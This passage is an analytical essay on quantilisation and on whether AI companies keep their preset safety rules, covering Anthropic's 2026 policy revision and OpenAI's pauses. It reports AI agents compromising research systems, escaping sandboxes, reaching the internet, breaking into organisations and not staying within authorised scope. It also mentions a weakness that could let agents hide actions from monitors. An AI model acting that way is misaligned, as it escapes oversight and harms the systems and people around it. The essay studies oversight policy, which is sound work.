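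When estimates have only ordinary errors, quantilising loses value. In the earlier ten-project example of the optimizer's curse, the project with the highest estimate was worth 1.09 on average, while a random pick from the top three would be worth only about 0.75. Rough estimates alone are therefore not a reason to quantilise, and a funder should consider it only if she fears a hidden disaster near the top of her list.

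She also needs a baseline that rarely does serious harm. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect one. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but she shouldn't leave out the mistakes she often makes herself. This is reasonable for familiar tasks, but if careful people have already made AI more dangerous by founding companies, a quantilizer that imitates them could be ten times as harmful as they are and still be within the bound. The danger also grows with repeated choices. In the example with 100 actions, ten independent choices give the baseline about a 10% chance of at least one disaster, and the quantilizer a 65% chance.

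LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the rule as a proposed AI design, though more a theoretical tool than something engineers could build. It doesn't seem to have become a serious proposal for human decisions. A person could follow something like it by listing what several careful colleagues might do in her position, ranking the options and picking at random from the best few. This would limit her to actions that at least one of them would consider.

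Quantilizing would protect the world from most reckless schemes, but it would also rule out a pivotal act almost completely. If careful people would burn all GPUs one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would do it at most one time in 100,000. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument that only an act on that scale can prevent extinction will think the rule makes extinction certain, while those who reject the argument will see making such acts so rare as a good reason to adopt the rule.

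### Rivals to expected value, or cheaper ways to approximate it?

Simple heuristics are alternatives to expected value mainly as a procedure for making decisions. Gigerenzer and Brighton judge them by their predictive accuracy, and that accuracy matters just as much to someone who judges actions by their expected value.

It is less clear whether robust satisficing is a standard for what makes a decision right or a procedure for making decisions. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* raises the possibility that methods like Lempert's are new standards. Mogensen and Thorstad lean towards treating robust satisficing as a standard, because a procedure would need evidence that it works. Lempert's methods are recent and the policies' effects will take generations to appear, so existing studies look at how officials use the tools and what they think of them rather than at the policies'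 results.

Even as a standard, the rule can be close to expected value. Mogensen and Thorstad cite a 1972 paper on a similar rule. It showed that counting acceptable outcomes gives the same answer as maximising expected utility if all outcomes are equally likely, acceptable ones are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives already values outcomes this way, so the rule adds only the assumption that they are equally likely, which is a strange assumption to make about extinction.

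Quantilisation keeps the expected-value estimates but limits how far anyone can act on them. One of Taylor's posts describes quantilisers as maximising expected utility under a conservative limit on cost. The limit covers harms that the estimates leave out, so calculating the known consequences more accurately can't replace it.

Only the argument from ranges and unawareness denies that there is always a correct expected value to approximate. It also creates a difficulty for the other rules because, as DiGiovanni points out, an altruist has no reason to follow a heuristic unless she has grounds to think it tracks the consequences. Researchers can check this for school dropout rates. For AI risk, DiGiovanni suggests an indirect test. Researchers could compare forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often unforeseen considerations have overturned earlier conclusions, and see which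 methods still work as such surprises become more common.

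## Do AI companies keep rules they set for themselves in advance?

A bounded heuristic limits the harm from a bad estimate only if people still follow it when the estimate favours breaking it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which lists the abilities that would make an AI model dangerous and the steps the company promises to take if a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In their strictest form, these frameworks require managers to stop when a model reaches a danger threshold and wait until safeguards are ready.

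### Why a company might bind itself

A company that decides case by case whether to halt a model has to decide when halting is difficult, because its managers have already spent heavily on the model, rivals are close behind, and the test results are open to dispute. The company may also most want to sell the model it has most reason to halt, since a model that can break into well-defended computers is probably also an excellent programmer.

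A promise also affects what people do before they have to keep it. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted its policy to act as a "forcing function". Staff who know they can't release a model without a certain safeguard have a reason to build it in time. Anthropic reports that this worked for its third safety level, ASL-3. To meet that standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. It had also hoped rivals would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

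A company gets much of the benefit of promising to follow a rule up front, by earning the trust of staff, customers and officials. Most of the losses come later, when a model reaches the threshold and keeping the promise means giving up sales and perhaps the company's lead. At that point, breaking the promise will often look better on a narrow calculation. Economists call this problem time inconsistency.

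People often compare Anthropic's policy to Odysseus's order that his crew tie him to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens and ignore him if he begged to be released. An AI company has nobody quite like that crew. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

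### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to comply with its safety procedures, according to wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet.

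Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are out before the results arrive. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

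The first reason is the most serious for anyone who favours preset rules, because a threshold spares managers an argument only if they can tell when a model has crossed it. But a company can deal with that by acting as soon as it can't rule out a crossing, and Anthropic says it took this precaution with its existing safeguards. The third reason describes a case the old promise already covered, since it required a company that couldn't build the required safeguards to stop. Anthropic therefore needed a further argument for carrying on, and in the new policy it argued that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

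Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving a "highly capable" model. Roughly, this means a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or one that arrives as AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automated research. First, if Anthropic has such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it can match them.

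These promises don't cover the case where a careless rival is close behind, which is the one that people who fear a race worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it would have to decide under the pressure that a preset rule is meant to avoid.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky, giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself not to change course later, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

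A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy did bind the company. He said he had been asking them about another promise he thought Anthropic had made, not to advance AI capabilities, and in almost every conversation they contrasted the policy with any vaguer promises. If his memory is accurate, Anthropic kept to the policy's text but not to its employees' account of it, and an outsider deciding whether to trust the company would probably have relied on that account.

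Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Anthropic's argument about rivals leaves out this loss of trust. A broken promise makes later promises less credible, including a promise to pause if others do.

Yudkowsky said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. A commenter on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wanted proof that Yudkowsky had doubted it beforehand, since people often misremember having seen things coming. The request was fair. Companies should write down their rules, and critics who expect a company to abandon a rule should write down that prediction too.

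Yudkowsky's advice in 2008 implied that someone who revises her rules honestly should sometimes find that they were too lenient. Anthropic passes this test, according to its policy's changelog. In October 2024 it added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in April 2026 it gave the Trust the power to request outside review. But it also relaxed several rules. It lengthened the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders. In July 2026 it decided that a model wouldn't cross the automated-research threshold if AI tools were only keeping up a rate of progress that would otherwise have slowed. Its two remaining promises to delay depend on that threshold.

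Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are persuasive. In May 2025, for instance, it argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Still, a company loses much of the benefit of setting a standard early if it narrows the standard in the month it first has to meet it.

### When does pausing lower the risk?

Anthropic's argument about careless rivals can be correct, and a simple calculation shows when. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company is in the lead. If it carries on, it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If it pauses to improve its safeguards and keeps its lead, the chance falls to 5%. If the pause costs it the lead, a careless rival gets there first and has a 20% chance of causing one. With $\ell$ as the chance that pausing loses the lead, the risk in per cent after a pause is

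$$5(1-\ell)+20\,\ell=5+15\,\ell$$

This is below 10 only if $\ell$ is below one third. The company estimates $\ell$ itself, and a higher estimate gives it a better excuse to carry on. If $\ell is really 25%, pausing lowers the risk to 8.75%. But a company that estimates it at 40% will expect pausing to raise the risk to 11%, so it will carry on in good conscience.

The answer depends just as much on how dangerous the company thinks its rival is.

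| Rival's chance of causing a catastrophe | Pausing lowers the risk if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 14% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader, pausing lowers the risk unless it is certain to cost the lead. But people at an AI company may well think their own company is the careful one. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI over safety. Suppose two companies each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, but each believes the other's chance is 40%. Suppose also that pausing has a 25% chance of losing the lead, and otherwise halves the leader's risk to 5%. Each company would think pausing raises the overall risk from 10% to 13.75%, so neither would pause. Yet pausing by whichever company was ahead would actually cut the risk to 6.25%.

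A company that always pauses avoids these errors but makes others. Suppose the chance of losing the lead is 10% on half the occasions when the question comes up and 50% on the other half. Pausing then gives a risk of 6.5% on the first kind of occasion and 12.5% on the second, an average of 9.5%. A company that estimated the chance correctly each time would pause only on the first kind and average 8.25%. If its estimates were always 25 points too high, at 35% and 75%, it would never pause and would face a risk of 10%. In this example, always pausing is worse than accurate judgement but better than biased judgement.

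This result isn't guaranteed either. If the chance of losing the lead were 70% on the second kind of occasion, always pausing would give an average risk of 11%, which is worse than never pausing. Anthropic in effect expects such a future. It may be right, particularly about open-ended pauses, because a rival is much more likely to catch up in a year than in two weeks.

Anthropic has put some checks on its own estimate. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report, and Anthropic must set out what it knows about those competitors. Otherwise the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide.

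OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also allows the company to relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has produced an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are stricter than requiring only an estimate that a pause would probably lose the race, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

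### OpenAI's pauses

The publication Transformer headlined its report on Anthropic's change "The end of voluntary pauses". Within months, OpenAI had voluntarily paused more than once.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | Part played by a preset rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | A service used in training | The discovery that AI agents had compromised its research systems | None apparent |
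| Two weeks in summer | Some training of models meant for release | Mainly the same incident | A general promise to slow down when necessary |
| From 7 August | Work on its Astra model that didn't meet new security controls | Tests that couldn't rule out a "Critical" ability to attack computers | The threshold prompted the response |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | A rule from August may have covered one training run |
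| Autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The need for more time to meet safety standards | OpenAI had tightened its requirements since July |

The clearest case of a company applying a preset rule is OpenAI's on 7 August. Under its framework, OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. When a model reaches that level, OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It tightened its controls and paused the Astra work that did not meet them.

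OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold, which was stricter than the wording required. But it didn't halt all development of Astra, and the rule lets work resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that it considers good enough. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI responded because of the threshold, but its managers chose the response during the emergency.

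On 28 August OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the company's own safeguards sufficient for release. In tests modelled on the July break-in at Hugging Face, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, while an earlier model without its usual safeguards did so 56% of the time. OpenAI designed and marked these tests itself.

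### Pauses after something went wrong

The Hugging Face break-in led to a wider pause than the Critical threshold did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems, and shut down a service used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, but *Path to Astra* describes the two-week pause as a response to the break-in.

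OpenAI had not judged any model to be Critical in July, so the agents did their damage below the level at which its framework called for a halt. OpenAI had foreseen in the framework that a model might escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The framework required protection against misbehaviour at the lower "High" level, but only for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI later acknowledged that it hadn't monitored every training run and test in which models used tools.

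In September OpenAI described the summer pause as putting into action its commitment to respond, including by slowing or stopping, whenever it found that going ahead would pose an unacceptable risk. Someone still has to judge at the time what is unacceptable, so this commitment isn't a bounded heuristic. Almost any decision to pause or carry on would be consistent with it.

OpenAI set a much more precise rule in August. If its monitors signal that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing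 it three minutes later. The August rule would have covered that run, but OpenAI went beyond it and made a new decision to stop training and evaluating all its most capable models.

Companies may find narrow rules like this one easier to keep. A company loses little by stopping one run, and staff can tell when half an hour has passed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report, says that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order. None of these rules commits a company to stopping its most important project for as long as necessary, which is a much harder promise to make.

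OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. In some tests the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

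OpenAI did learn quickly from its mistakes, but a company can learn this way only from accidents that people survive. Cappelen and colleagues' puzzle about the falling climber depended on whether a small disaster would prevent a large one. Here, a break-in and an escape each led OpenAI to stop for a couple of weeks, repair the faults and continue towards more powerful models.

The shelved release is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI now requires a safety review before its staff can use a research model, and another before release. If the model failed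 such a review, a rule stopped a valuable product, as a safety framework should. However, OpenAI tightened these requirements after July, so the rule may have been only weeks or months old.

Anthropic also stopped outside cybersecurity tests that summer and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). According to Anadolu Agency, the company had revealed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its scaling policy promised delays only for models that could automate AI research or bring a comparable acceleration, so it probably made this decision at the time too, rather than following a rule set in advance.

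### Who checks?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. They have reason to publicise a pause, because it makes them look responsible, and much less reason to mention a threshold they passed without stopping. Outsiders can't count those cases, so a list of pauses can't show how often companies keep their rules.

The losses from the pauses are also hard to judge. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million. That figure excludes the lost time, which was probably the greater sacrifice. If engineers needed that time for repairs anyway, a pause is weak evidence of what the company would give up to keep a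 promise.

In October two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public learned on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier.

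Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a partial remedy in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. This fits its reasoning in February, because a company can let evaluators in without giving up its lead, but might lose the race if it slows down alone. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI could have checked the repairs before training restarted, but could have held the company to a rule only if it had the power to delay the restart.
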